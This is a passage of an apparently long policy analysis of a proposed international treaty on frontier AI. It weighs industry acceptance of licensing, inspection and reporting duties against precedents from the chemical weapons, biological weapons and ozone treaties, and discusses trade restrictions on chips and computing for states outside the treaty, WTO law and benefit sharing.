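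A separate statute could solve part of this problem. China's civilian government and Central Military Commission jointly issued its rules on arms exports, and a treaty could require them to do the same for its AI rules. The duty should also cover any training run on a member state's territory, "whoever orders or conducts it", so that a Communist Party or military body can't claim to be exempt because it is not a company. State secrets law needs an explicit exception for inspectors and the staff who answer their questions, since an engineer who explained a log to a foreign inspector might otherwise risk prison.

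If China instead declared its filing system equivalent, other governments should ask to see what the CAC examined in a few recent cases. If the files were full of test questions about politics and had nothing on cyberattacks or the security of the model weights, those governments could reject the claim without arguing about the wording of Chinese law.

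## Getting AI companies to accept the duties

A licensing law is easier to pass and run if the companies it covers don't fight it. Two weapons treaties show industry's influence. Chemical companies helped shape the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) and lobbied for it. Drug and biotechnology companies were wary of a similar inspection system for the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), and the United States rejected that system in 2001.

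### Chemical companies and the CWC

American chemical makers had reasons to want a ban on chemical weapons. A gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, had killed thousands of people in 1984, and Iraq was making poison gas with ingredients from Western suppliers. The companies' trade group, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, joined the negotiations instead of opposing them. In 1989 an Akzo plant in West Virginia hosted a trial inspection. That September, companies from many countries told a conference of governments and industry in Canberra that they supported a ban.

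Chemical companies wanted to keep their secrets, know what inspections would involve, and have light rules for plants of little military interest. They got most of this. The Chemical Weapons Convention protects secrets, limits inspections, and exempts plants that make only hydrocarbons or explosives. It also delayed inspections of ordinary chemical plants until the fourth year after it entered into force. But it gave no company the power to veto an inspection.

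The association then lobbied for US ratification, partly because the convention restricts trade with states outside it. The Senate consented by 74 votes to 26 in April 1997. Industry support cannot fully explain this result, because the association had also backed the convention in September 1996, when supporters called off a vote they expected to lose. Bob Dole, then the Republican candidate for president, had just come out against the convention. By April, Dole had changed his mind and senators had negotiated 28 conditions.

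Histories of the CWC, such as Jonathan Tucker's *War of Nerves* (2006), trace the agreement mainly to events between governments: Iraq's gas attacks, the end of the Cold War and the American decision in 1991 to give up chemical weapons entirely. Chemical companies helped make the inspection rules workable and deprived the treaty's opponents of a good argument.

### Drug companies and the BWC protocol

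Governments began negotiating an inspection protocol for the Biological Weapons Convention in 1995. PhRMA, the American drug industry's trade group, opposed routine visits and wanted inspections only after a specific accusation and a vote by states. It also wanted companies to control what inspectors saw. A single microbe strain or production method could be worth more to a drug company than a whole plant was to a chemical company. Drug companies also had less to gain than chemical companies, because the Biological Weapons Convention does not restrict trade with countries outside the treaty, as the Chemical Weapons Convention does.

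Negotiators gave way on much of this. The chairman's draft of March 2001 limited random visits to two days, required two weeks' notice, and let the host decide how much access to give. The United States rejected the draft in July anyway. Its envoy, Donald Mahley, argued that the protocol would not catch cheats and would put business secrets and national security at risk. The concessions meant to reassure companies had strengthened the objection that it would not catch cheats.

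Scholars disagree about why the protocol failed. Kenneth Ward, in *The BWC Protocol: Mandate for Failure* (2004), blames the negotiating mandate, which required something that inspections of biology could not deliver. Jez Littlewood's *The Biological Weapons Convention: A Failed Revolution* (2005) spreads the responsibility over many governments. The US government also had secrets of its own, including undisclosed biodefence projects that the *New York Times* revealed in September 2001. One of them built and tested a model of a germ bomb. Industry's opposition probably made the protocol easier to reject, but it might have been rejected even if drug companies had been satisfied with it.

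AI developers are closer to the drug companies, since an inspector could learn most of what makes a developer valuable. They also have a reason to resist that neither older industry had, because a treaty on frontier AI would restrict their main business. The bans on chemical and biological weapons did not restrict the products that chemical and drug companies sold.

### Three proposals from company heads

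In June and July 2026, the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all called for outside testing of frontier models. A company can support such testing and still make every decision itself. To accept a binding duty, it must also agree that someone else may refuse it permission or punish it.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, goes furthest. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he compares frontier models to aircraft and wants government to block or reverse the release of any that fail safety tests. Axios described this as a power to block releases from the first day. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) is more cautious. It presents blocking as one of several options and says that governments could begin with a lighter measure.

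Under that option, the agency could fine a developer or forbid further releases only after one of four listed failings, such as a missing report or an outside evaluator's finding that a model poses a significant risk of catastrophe. It might have to go to court to do either, and it could not act on its own view of the risk. So the evaluator's judgement would often decide whether the agency could act, and Anthropic suggests assigning evaluators at random in high-stakes cases.

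OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a blueprint for a federal law, would require the most capable models to be tested by the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) before release. The developer would still decide whether to release them. Khan (2026), a commentary of the same name from the Institute for Security and Technology, quotes the clause that CAISI is "not to approve or block deployments". If CAISI missed its deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty.

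Suppose the deadline is 30 days, CAISI has two teams, and each test takes 20 days. If four companies submit models on the same day, the teams finish the first two tests on day 20 and the other two on day 40. The second two models can therefore go on sale on day 30 with their tests half done. Khan proposes a limited extension instead of automatic permission, which would prevent this as long as CAISI had enough staff to finish the remaining tests during the extension.

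Some supporters like the plan because it does not require a licence. Dean Ball, a critic of licensing who later joined OpenAI, welcomed testing by a civilian agency as a way to keep it from becoming a licensing regime, according to thezvi's *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*.

In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, Google DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis proposes a standards body that industry would largely pay for. He models it on FINRA, the private body that regulates American stockbrokers under government supervision. Developers would at first submit models for testing voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, a frontier model would have to pass them before anyone could offer it in the United States.

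That second stage would amount to a release licence. Stockbrokers who deal with the public must generally belong to FINRA, which can expel them. But the essay sets no date for the change and does not specify who would decide that the tests were good enough. Hassabis wanted the body running by the end of 2026, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). The White House was soon reviewing a plan on the same model, as Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy note in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*.

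Only one of these proposals, from OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman, centres on an international body. According to Axios's summary of his *Financial Times* article, an American-led forum would certify countries and companies, and those that failed could lose access to frontier models and markets. This resembles the certification of jurisdictions that Robert Trager and co-authors proposed in 2023, except that one country would lead it. China would be unlikely to accept certification by an American-led forum.

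### From the July statement to the White House accord

The employees' open letter of July, "Pacing the Frontier", had more than 1,200 signatures, including those of Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. The signatories asked for tools to slow development, not for an immediate slowdown, and their signatures do not commit their employers.

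Companies might want binding rules because each is under pressure not to slow down alone. A duty that applied to all of them could make every company safer without any of them falling behind the others.

On 12 September the heads of the four largest American developers endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. Amodei published an essay, Elon Musk of xAI wrote "Dario is right", and Altman and Hassabis added their support. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, wondered whether they agreed on what "slow" meant. Amodei wrote in his essay that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over China. Finke estimated that lead at about seven months in 2026, so the offer is fairly small without a Chinese commitment.

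ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reports that the essay ranks possible agreements with authoritarian governments by difficulty. The easiest would ban a few plainly dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. A harder one would require tests before release. The hardest of the three, and the only one that would restrict development itself, would limit how fast AI systems can build their own successors.

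One promise in the essay took effect immediately. Anthropic committed to giving outside evaluators ongoing access like its own employees have, with offices, badges and company laptops. Altman said on social media that OpenAI would do the same.

On 29 September, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. OpenAI's president signed for that company in place of Altman. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control. Each company should monitor its models during training and use, have an internal team check that monitoring, hire an independent outside auditor, and make a board committee responsible for fixing problems.

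The two-page accord sets no penalties and names no enforcer. Trump called it morally binding and said that companies should police themselves. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarizes the terms in much the same way, with an instruction to press ahead. A board that ignored its auditor would break a promise but no new rule. Still, the accord covers training as well as release, and it puts the heads of Meta, xAI and Nvidia on record as accepting outside audits. It also acknowledges that law might eventually replace the voluntary measures, so a signatory would find it awkward to object to audits in principle.

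### Which duties each company has endorsed

Some companies supported more of these duties in 2023 than they do now. Altman suggested licensing or registration for models above a capability threshold in his written testimony to the US Senate that May. The same month, OpenAI proposed an international authority that could inspect the most advanced projects. Microsoft's *Governing AI: A Blueprint for the Future* supported licences for highly capable models and the data centres that run them, as well as advance notice of large training runs. Binding rules were unlikely to come soon, so the companies risked little by making these statements. Anthropic has moved the other way, from supporting transparency laws to asking for government power to block releases.

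The EU's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI is better evidence, because signatories use it to show compliance with the AI Act. Its safety chapter covers incident reports and outside evaluation. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI signed the whole code, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

The table counts published proposals and signed commitments, but not posts on social media.

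| Company | Licensing | Declaration | Inspection | Criminal liability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Power to block releases, no licence for training | Incidents, and risk reports every six months | Outside evaluators with employee-like access | No, civil penalties only |
| OpenAI | Suggested in 2023; the 2026 blueprint has tests without a power to block | Incidents, and measurements of AI improving itself | International inspectors in 2023; CAISI and certified assessors in 2026 | No |
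| Google DeepMind | A release test, compulsory only later | Incidents in the EU; models up to 30 days before release | Tests by the standards body | No |
| Microsoft | Yes, in 2023 | Large training runs, in 2023 | Outside testing | No |
| Amazon | None known | Incidents in the EU | Outside evaluators in the EU | No |
| xAI | None known | Incidents in the EU | Outside auditors | No |
| Meta | None known | None known | Outside auditors | No |
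| Nvidia | None known | None known | Outside auditors | No |

None of the three proposals from the summer of 2026 would require developers to get a licence before training or to declare their chips, and none mentions foreign inspectors. The companies have mostly accepted having their finished models examined, but the most important treaty duties apply before a model is finished.

No company supports criminal liability, but some could arise indirectly. Anthropic wants developers to certify every year that they followed their own safety frameworks, with civil penalties for misstatements. Knowingly making a material false statement to a federal agency is already a crime in the United States, so an executive who signed a false certificate could face prosecution even if no new offence were created.

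### Chips, clouds, open weights and Chinese firms

Nvidia's duties under a treaty would differ from those of developers. Its sales records would help inspectors trace chips, and locks inside its chips could enforce a licence. Nvidia seems more likely to accept sharing records than installing locks. In August 2025 it publicly rejected "kill switches" and backdoors in its products, arguing that they would create weaknesses for hackers to exploit. That December it was reported to have built optional software that lets customers check where their chips are. Drafters could begin by requiring sales records and leave locks until trials have shown they are secure.

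For cloud providers, the main duties would be to know their customers and report large computing jobs. Microsoft endorsed customer checks in 2023. Neither Microsoft nor Amazon signed the White House accord, although both rent computing power to frontier developers. Providers would worry that a customer might move to a competitor with looser checks, so they have good reason to want the same checks everywhere.

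Developers that publish their weights have more to fear from a release licence, because they cannot withdraw a model later and an authority would have to be stricter with them. Hassabis would give them seats on the standards body's board and apply the same tests to open and closed models. Some other duties fit them badly; Khan points out, for example, that a developer cannot observe incidents once other people are running the weights. A workable compromise might let the company offer the model through its own servers for six months, then decide whether to publish the weights based on what happened.

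In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, also signed voluntary safety commitments under a Chinese industry alliance. The commitments covered testing and transparency but did not mention licences for training. Berkowitz saw no Chinese equivalent of the September calls to slow down. But Chinese developers already need the regulator's acceptance before offering a public service, and they would find it hard to refuse a treaty duty that the leadership had approved. Their consent matters more for learning whether they follow the law than for passing it.

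### Would licensing entrench the largest firms?

The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often seek regulation because it keeps competitors out. David Sacks, a former Trump official, applied this argument to AI in September. He dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for government, and wrote that if they did not, their calls were "just another bid for regulatory capture". When Amodei's proposals appeared in June, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) had already predicted accusations that Anthropic wanted strict rules to protect its own position.

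The suspicion about motives is hard to test, but certification would affect competitors whatever the motives are. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already have the lawyers and security teams it would require. Khan compares OpenAI's audits and tests to a tollbooth that a start-up reaches just as it tries to develop frontier AI.

The best reply to the capture argument is to require licences only above a high compute threshold. Suppose an application costs $3 million and an H100 rents for $2 an hour. A training run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 69 million H100-hours, which cost about $140 million, so the application adds about 2%. At 10^24 FLOP the chips cost only $1.4 million, and the application would more than triple the total cost. The capture argument is therefore weak if licensing starts at 10^26 FLOP, but strong if it starts at MIRI's limits.

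Fees can also vary with the size of the run. A fee of 1% of the rental value would cost $1.4 million for a run of 10^26 FLOP and $28 million for Tarn's run of 2 × 10^27. Lower fees for smaller runs give small companies only limited help, because a three-month wait may hurt them more than the fee. The authority could also give first-time applicants a named official, standard forms and free tests.

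Exempting small companies is riskier than exempting small training runs, so a treaty would do better to exempt the runs. Anthropic proposes covering only developers that train above 10^25 FLOP and also either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion on research and development. A start-up could rent the chips for a run the size of Grok 4's, about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, for roughly $700 million at $2 an hour per chip. If its other research cost less than $300 million and it had few sales, it would be exempt. According to Lawfare, start-ups also dispute that the $500 million revenue tests in state laws spare them the burden.

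Hassabis would exempt every model below the frontier and keep updating the benchmarks that define it. This has the same drawback as a compute threshold that rises with the frontier, since a model that needed a test in January could be exempt by December.

Regulatory capture can also produce rules that are too weak. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* found that the strictest state bills had failed, while modest ones that resembled industry practice became law. Khan warns that companies could shape a neutral law by helping to write the tests that determine what counts as dangerous. Drafters should let developers comment on the tests and supply data, but public officials should write the final version and keep some test questions secret.

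### Terms that could win acceptance

| Term | Effect on the duty | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| The same rules for all major competitors | Strengthens it, since nobody loses by complying | Start the duties when the main AI states have passed their laws |
| Checks at release only | Weakens it, since companies can use models internally and thieves can steal them | A separate licence for the largest training runs |
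| Automatic permission after a deadline | Weakens it most when the authority is busiest | One extension, and a budget that grows with applications |
| Court approval before a model is blocked | Limits arbitrary decisions but costs time | A temporary halt while the court decides |
| Industry funding | Pays for expert staff but gives large payers influence | A compulsory levy, with no say over staff or results |
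| A national law that replaces state laws | Simplifies compliance but could leave a gap | State laws lapse only when the national authority is working |
| A high compute threshold | Reduces costs for small firms but misses efficient dangerous models | Regular review, and no revenue test |

Common rules are the most valuable of these terms because competition law may forbid rivals to agree among themselves to slow down. Altman said that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption before working on safety, but a promise to limit production would carry more legal risk than a promise to share test results. If a statute imposed the limit, each company would be obeying the law instead of making a deal with its competitors.

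Industry funding is acceptable only if government keeps the final authority. The campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) would eventually let approved private firms do much of the checking, but argues that they can never replace the state's authority to act when they fail. A treaty gives the state another reason to keep that authority, because it owes the duty to other governments and cannot blame a standards body for a missed violation.

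Limiting checks to releases would weaken the treaty more than any other concession. It would probably win over Google DeepMind, whose proposal centres on tests before release, but it would let Tarn train its largest model and use it internally without permission. OpenAI has already gone further in its blueprint, which, as Khan reproduces it, would also require periodic outside assessments that cover powerful models in internal use, with findings sent to CAISI. The drug industry's case suggests caution, since a weakened text can lose the support of governments that want to catch cheats.

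The September promise of employee-like access is a better starting point for a bargain. Anthropic has let outside evaluators work inside the company with badges and laptops, and OpenAI has said it will do the same. A national authority could appoint these evaluators, let them compare computing logs with the licence, and require them to report what they find. The companies would be giving little more access than they have already promised, but they could no longer withdraw it when an evaluator became inconvenient.

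## Restricting trade with states that stay outside

AI companies are more willing to accept rules that also bind their competitors, but a treaty binds only the companies in states that join. A developer with no link to any member state could train a frontier model without a licence in a state outside the treaty. Most weapons and environmental treaties that faced this problem restricted what their members could trade with states that had not joined.

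Trade restrictions on non-parties aim to stop the regulated activity from moving to those states and to make joining the treaty worthwhile. *Non-Party Trade Provisions in Multilateral Environmental Agreements* (2023), a technical note for the plastics treaty negotiations, similarly states that non-parties need a reason to ratify and should not benefit from other states' efforts without making comparable efforts themselves.

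Trade restrictions can press a state to join the treaty or keep large training runs from moving there, but a measure that does one may not do the other. If members stop buying a non-party's steel, its government has a reason to join, but developers can still train there. Refusing to sell it AI chips makes large training runs hard to move there, but adds no reason to join if its government never wanted the chips.

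### Chemicals and the CWC

The Chemical Weapons Convention has barred its members from trading Schedule 2 chemicals with non-parties since 29 April 2000, three years after it entered into force. The rule for Schedule 3 chemicals is milder because industry uses them in large quantities (phosgene for plastics, for example). Rautenbach and Kumar explain in *Chemical Weapons Convention* that a member may export them if the recipient state certifies the quantities, the end users and the peaceful purpose, and promises not to pass them on. The certificate is meant to prevent diversion to weapons, but it gives a state little reason to join, since a non-party can still import the chemicals with some extra paperwork.

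Rautenbach and Kumar, who work for the OPCW, write that the trade measures helped promote membership of the convention, but they give no figures. The convention had 87 members at the start, 129 at the end of 1999, 141 at the end of 2000 and 193 today. Twelve states joined in 2000, the year the Schedule 2 ban began, compared with about 16 a year before that, so there was no obvious jump. Egypt, Israel and North Korea are still outside, and access to a few industrial chemicals evidently did not outweigh their security reasons for staying out.

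Enforcement was also patchy. According to the OPCW, only 108 members (57%) had fully written the ban into national law twelve years after it began.

### CFCs and the Montreal Protocol

The 1987 Montreal Protocol limits CFCs and other chemicals that damage the ozone layer. The original text of *Article 4*, on the UN Environment Programme's website, required members to ban imports of these chemicals from non-members by January 1990, a year after the protocol took effect. A company that moved its CFC factory to a non-member would therefore lose its main customers. From 1993, the article also barred developing-country members from exporting the chemicals to non-members, and a 1990 amendment extended the export ban to all members that accepted the amendment. Non-members that used CFCs would then run short of them.

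The members then restricted products that contained CFCs, such as refrigerators. They also considered banning products made with CFCs but not containing them, such as circuit boards cleaned with CFC solvent. In 1993 they concluded that such a ban was not feasible (UNEP, Decision V/17), because customs officers could not tell which solvent a factory had used.

Two details of the amended text published by UNEP are worth copying. Members can exempt a non-party if it has submitted its data and they find it in full compliance, as they did for Colombia in 1992. A state also counts as a non-party for any substance whose limits it has not accepted. Under an AI treaty, a member that rejected a lower compute threshold could similarly lose its chip imports until it accepted the new figure.

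The Montreal Protocol began in January 1989 with about 30 members and now has 198, including the European Union. According to Duncan Brack, its negotiators later disagreed about the purpose of its trade rules. Some thought the rules were mainly meant to maximise participation, while others thought they were meant to stop industry from moving to countries outside the protocol, with greater participation as a side effect.

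The economist Scott Barrett argued in *Environment and Statecraft* (2003) that trade restrictions were essential to the Montreal Protocol's success. The usual example is South Korea, which was building up its own CFC industry but depended on exports, and joined in 1992. Members had also agreed in 1990 on a fund of $160 million to help developing countries, with another $80 million if China and India joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. Chemical companies were developing substitutes at the same time, so it is hard to say how much the trade rules contributed. They probably mattered more than those of the Chemical Weapons Convention, because many countries wanted to export goods that contained CFCs.

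### What members could withhold

| What members withhold | Does it stop training from moving? | Does it give a reason to join? | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI chips | Yes, for large runs | Yes, if the state wants data centres | Smuggling and chips already there |
| Chip-making equipment | Only after several years | Yes, if the state plans a chip industry | Domestic equipment makers |
| Cloud computing | Yes, if providers check their customers | Yes, and quickly | Companies that rent under another name |
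| Access to models | No | Yes, for most businesses | Models with downloadable weights |
| Access to markets | Only if the developer needs the customers | Yes, for exporters | Nobody can tell which goods AI helped to make |

Altman's proposed forum would use the last two. Chips are the best choice for a treaty that controls training, because withholding them serves both aims. The chip supply is also unusually concentrated. Belfield notes that each dual-use product on the main nuclear export control list has 6 to 59 manufacturers, while many steps in making AI chips have only one to three.

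The companies at these steps are in several countries, though, and The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* criticizes American controls for forcing Japan and the Netherlands into the contest with China. A treaty could at least give both governments a say in the rules their companies must follow.

Members can withdraw cloud computing and model access much faster than chips. A chip keeps working for years after its sale, while a cloud provider can end a rental the same day and a developer can cut off model access almost as quickly. Schneider (2026) reported in *Emergency Pod* that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 went offline three days after its launch, when the US government restricted foreign access to it in June 2026. The restriction also affected Canadians, so a treaty that uses model access as a reward would need to stop one member from cutting off the others.

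### Tying chips to membership

The MIRI draft has the strictest chip rule. The technical body must approve every chip transfer, and by default it approves transfers among members and refuses transfers to non-parties. Transfers of chip-making equipment need the consent of the whole Executive Council, even between members. Scher and colleagues explain that equipment is controlled more tightly because chips last only a few years, while a state that joined, built a chip industry and then withdrew could keep producing chips for much longer.

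Non-parties could still rent monitored chips in member states. Scher and colleagues suggest that members could also end these rentals and block non-parties from using AI models online if they needed to apply more pressure.

Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced chips but is unlikely to be able to join as a state, so a ban on chip trade with all non-parties would cut off the largest supplier. The draft's solution follows nuclear practice, where Taiwan accepts IAEA inspections under an agreement with the agency and the United States.

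Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement would let a state import advanced chips only if an international agency had certified its regulation of frontier AI. This requires more than membership, since a state could sign the treaty and still fail to pass the laws it requires. Robert Trager and co-authors would also ban imports of goods that uncertified states had made with the help of AI. Those bans would face a worse version of the problem that defeated the Montreal members, because a border inspection could not reveal, for example, that a chatbot had written part of the software in a washing machine.

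The United States has already tried to use chip exports to win agreements with individual countries. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy (2025) list this leverage as one of three aims of the "AI diffusion rule", which the Biden administration published in its last days. The other two were to control the technology and to promote American products. The Trump administration dropped the rule in May 2025. *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (Leber, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy, August 2026) found that Washington had greatly relaxed its chip controls on the United Arab Emirates without clearly getting anything in return.

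Exceptions can ruin a rule that limits trade to treaty members. In 2008 the main nuclear exporters allowed civilian nuclear trade with India, which had never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Other states could conclude that a large enough customer does not need to join. An AI treaty should therefore forbid members to make exceptions on their own and require a vote of all members for any exemption.

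### Whether to join: an example

Suppose a state called Maren earns $6 billion a year by staying outside the treaty, mostly from developers that want to train without a licence. It also gains $15 billion a year from foreign trade in AI services, such as renting computing power, using foreign models and selling its own AI products. Treaty members ban this trade with non-parties but at first let Maren buy chips. Maren can still trade with other non-parties, so its loss depends on how much of this trade is with members.

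| Members' share of AI services trade | Gain from staying out | Trade lost | Net result of staying out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $6.0 billion | $1.5 billion | +$4.5 billion |
| 30% | $6.0 billion | $4.5 billion | +$1.5 billion |
| 50% | $6.0 billion | $7.5 billion | −$1.5 billion |
| 90% | $6.0 billion | $13.5 billion | −$7.5 billion |

Maren should join once members account for more than 40% of trade, but does better outside below that level. Joining raises the members' share slightly, which may lead the next state to join. The share of trade matters much more than the number of members, so one large supplier can matter more than fifty small states. The table leaves out Maren's safety from dangerous AI because Maren benefits from other states' restraint whether or not it joins.

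Maren's gain from staying out could rise above $6 billion as other havens join the treaty, because developers looking for a haven would have fewer places to go. If Maren were the last haven and its earnings rose to $14 billion, staying out would pay even when members held 90% of the trade, because it would lose only $13.5 billion. A ban on services alone can therefore fail to bring in the last outsider. If members also withheld chips and Maren could fill only a tenth of its data centres, the $14 billion would fall to $1.4 billion, and joining would be clearly better.

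Trade restrictions can also start too early. If members with only 10% of the trade impose a ban, they lose customers without persuading other states to join. The Montreal Protocol could take effect only once its members accounted for two thirds of world consumption of the chemicals, and an AI treaty could set a similar condition for its trade rules.

### Throttling China

China is harder to persuade than Maren because it makes some of its own chips and sees AI as a matter of national power. In October 2026, Salib and Simon Goldstein proposed that Washington threaten to throttle Chinese AI development. This would most obviously mean tighter controls on chips and rented computing, which Washington would drop in return for a mutual slowdown.

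Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (December 2026) shows roughly how much such controls could achieve by comparing the computing power installed in the United States with the total available to Chinese firms under two American policies. In the first, Chinese firms rent computing power through large American cloud companies. In the second, the US government strictly enforces its controls on rentals and smuggling and withdraws licences for Nvidia's H200 chips.

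| American policy | US lead in 2027 | Lead in 2030 if Chinese chip production grows slowly | Lead in 2030 if it grows fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Managed access | 7 times | 5 times | 3 times |
| Strict controls | 12 times | 17 times | 5 times |

The threat of trade restrictions looks serious for the next few years. By 2030 its value will depend mostly on what Chinese chip factories can produce, so an American negotiator would do better to use it early.

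Export controls also give China a reason to join a treaty only if it expects Washington to lift them in return, and Beijing may doubt that Washington would. Many American supporters of the controls want them whether or not China signs anything. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026) published the argument that China favours AI arms control because it is behind and intends to cheat. Anyone who believes this will oppose lifting the controls even if China signs.

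Rewarding China with chips makes a later violation harder to deter, even if China is honest at first. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models a follower that is six months behind and secretly breaks a pause. The follower needs 12 months to catch up if it has less compute than the leader, but 4.4 months if it has equal compute. Deterring it in the equal-compute case takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring. The figures depend on the model's assumptions, but the direction is convincing because more chips would speed up any secret training run.

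Rented computing power is therefore a better reward than chips. American providers could offer it in steps as inspections in China succeeded, and withdraw it if the inspections stopped. China might reasonably object that this would leave it dependent on its rival, and ask for some chips of its own at declared sites.

### How much leverage exists in late 2026

The gap in chip production still gives the United States a lot of leverage over China. David Feith cites estimates from the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, that Huawei will make only 1% to 2% as much advanced AI computing capacity as the United States in 2026. But Beijing has shown that it will give up some chips to build its own industry. In May 2026, Chinese firms were following Beijing's guidance to hold back from H200 purchases that Washington had approved, according to AlterNet's *Trump chip deal with China 'a complete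 own goal'*, which cites Reuters. Withholding H200s is a weak threat when Beijing already discourages its companies from buying them. Chinese firms do still want American computing, since they have gone to some trouble to rent it abroad.

Enforcement of chip controls has been poor. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that the controls assume governments can check who uses a chip after its sale, detect diversion through third countries and stop restricted customers from renting equivalent computing, but provide none of these abilities. The United States had been investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore firm, for supplying American computing to Chinese customers. Rhodium Group describes reports that the Commerce Department paused the investigation and delayed sanctions for months. The department put the firm on its trade blacklist on 23 November. A treaty's chip register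 would make such diversion harder.

Threatening to withhold access to models is less effective when other models' weights can be downloaded. *Who Does Withholding Delay* (2026) notes that chip controls may slow the training of future models but cannot stop a Chinese laboratory from publishing one it has already trained. Since the best open models are only some months behind the leading closed ones, most businesses in a state outside the treaty could manage without American models.

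China is preparing to restrict its own AI exports. On 16 October it proposed controls on 23 AI technologies, including some for models, agents and computing clusters, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The draft would cover models containing restricted technology when a company deploys them overseas, but not foreigners' use of them through websites, apps or programming interfaces. It would also exempt technology already public through open-source releases or academic papers. Exporters have had to register certain transfers since the day of the announcement, while the rules are being finalised.

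China's proposed controls would ban the export of some technologies outright. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) lists the core technologies of large models trained on key sensitive national data, and of agents that serve defence or critical infrastructure. The commerce ministry calls the revision routine and says it targets no country, according to Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs*.

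If China joined a treaty, the draft would give it a legal tool for withholding AI technology from non-parties, which it would need to carry out a rule like MIRI's. China could also use this tool to respond to American restrictions.

### Trade law

Most states belong to the World Trade Organization (WTO), whose main agreement on goods is the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT). GATT generally forbids members to ban exports or to treat one member worse than another. A state that joined the WTO but not the AI treaty could still complain under these rules if treaty members refused to sell it chips.

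Treaty members would have two defences, the first of which is GATT Article XX, the general exceptions. It allows measures necessary to protect human life or health, provided they do not discriminate arbitrarily between countries where the same conditions prevail. In *US–Shrimp*, a case about American import rules to protect sea turtles, the United States lost in 1998 partly because it had negotiated seriously with some countries and not others. It won in 2001 after making the rules more flexible and trying to negotiate with the rest. An AI treaty would fit this reasoning well if it were open to every state and exempted outsiders that accept equivalent rules and inspections.

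Article XXI of the GATT, the security exception, lets a state take action that "it considers necessary" for its essential security interests in cases that include war or another emergency in international relations. Governments have long claimed that only the state invoking the exception may judge whether it applies, but in 2019 a WTO panel ruled, in a dispute between Russia and Ukraine, that panels can review whether an emergency exists. A risk of future catastrophe from AI might not qualify as one. Another clause covers action under the UN Charter to maintain peace and security, so the exception would cover trade restrictions required by a binding Security Council resolution, though any permanent member could veto that resolution.

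A WTO complaint would probably not stop the restrictions. China brought one against American chip controls in December 2022, and the controls remain. Since 2019, the WTO's appeals body has had too few members to hear cases, so a losing state can appeal and leave the dispute unresolved. No state challenged the Montreal Protocol's trade rules at GATT or the WTO. Cloud computing and model access fall under a separate agreement on services, which has similar exceptions but imposes some duties only in sectors that a state has chosen to open.

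### States with no frontier industry

Most countries have no frontier AI developer and did not create the risks that the treaty addresses. A country such as Kenya or Peru could object that it would have to pass a law and accept inspections just to keep buying what it can buy today, while the rich states kept the best models. The Non-Proliferation Treaty has faced a similar complaint for decades, because five states kept their nuclear weapons while the others promised never to build any.

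The Montreal Protocol addressed such objections with lighter duties and funding. Developing countries with low consumption had ten extra years to meet the limits, and industrial countries could exceed their own production limits slightly to supply them. For AI, the equivalent of lighter duties would be the short law suggested earlier for states without large data centres.

Benefit sharing could take several forms. Belfield's agency would promote research and access as well as monitor compliance. In one of Scher and Thiergart's scenarios, China is offered the previous generation of American models, or a share of the economic gains, in return for accepting an American lead. The same offer could go to smaller states. Giving 100 of them the use of 1,000 H100s each would cost about $1.75 billion a year, at $2 an hour per chip, and use about 0.5% of the world's frontier AI chips. The chips could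 stay at declared sites in other countries, so no new data centres would need inspecting.

Some governments would value assured access more than free computing, since a hospital that relies on a foreign model needs to know that the model will still work next month. The CWC offers a precedent: it bars members from maintaining restrictions among themselves that impede chemical trade for peaceful purposes. A similar AI clause might read: "No Party shall deny another Party in good standing the computing services or model access that it permits its own companies to buy, except by decision of the treaty body."

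The United States would probably refuse to sign that clause if it covered every state, since it would not want to supply Iran or North Korea even if they joined. A narrower promise would be easier to keep, such as one covering only rented computing at monitored sites and models that have been generally available for six months. If a member broke the promise for political reasons, the treaty body could require it to pay for a replacement from another supplier.

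China may offer these states an alternative. *Who Does Withholding Delay* reports that governments at the World AI Conference in July 2026 agreed to set up a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization in Shanghai. If China stayed outside the treaty, countries that lost American chips and models could turn to China for open models and, as its chip production grew, for chips.
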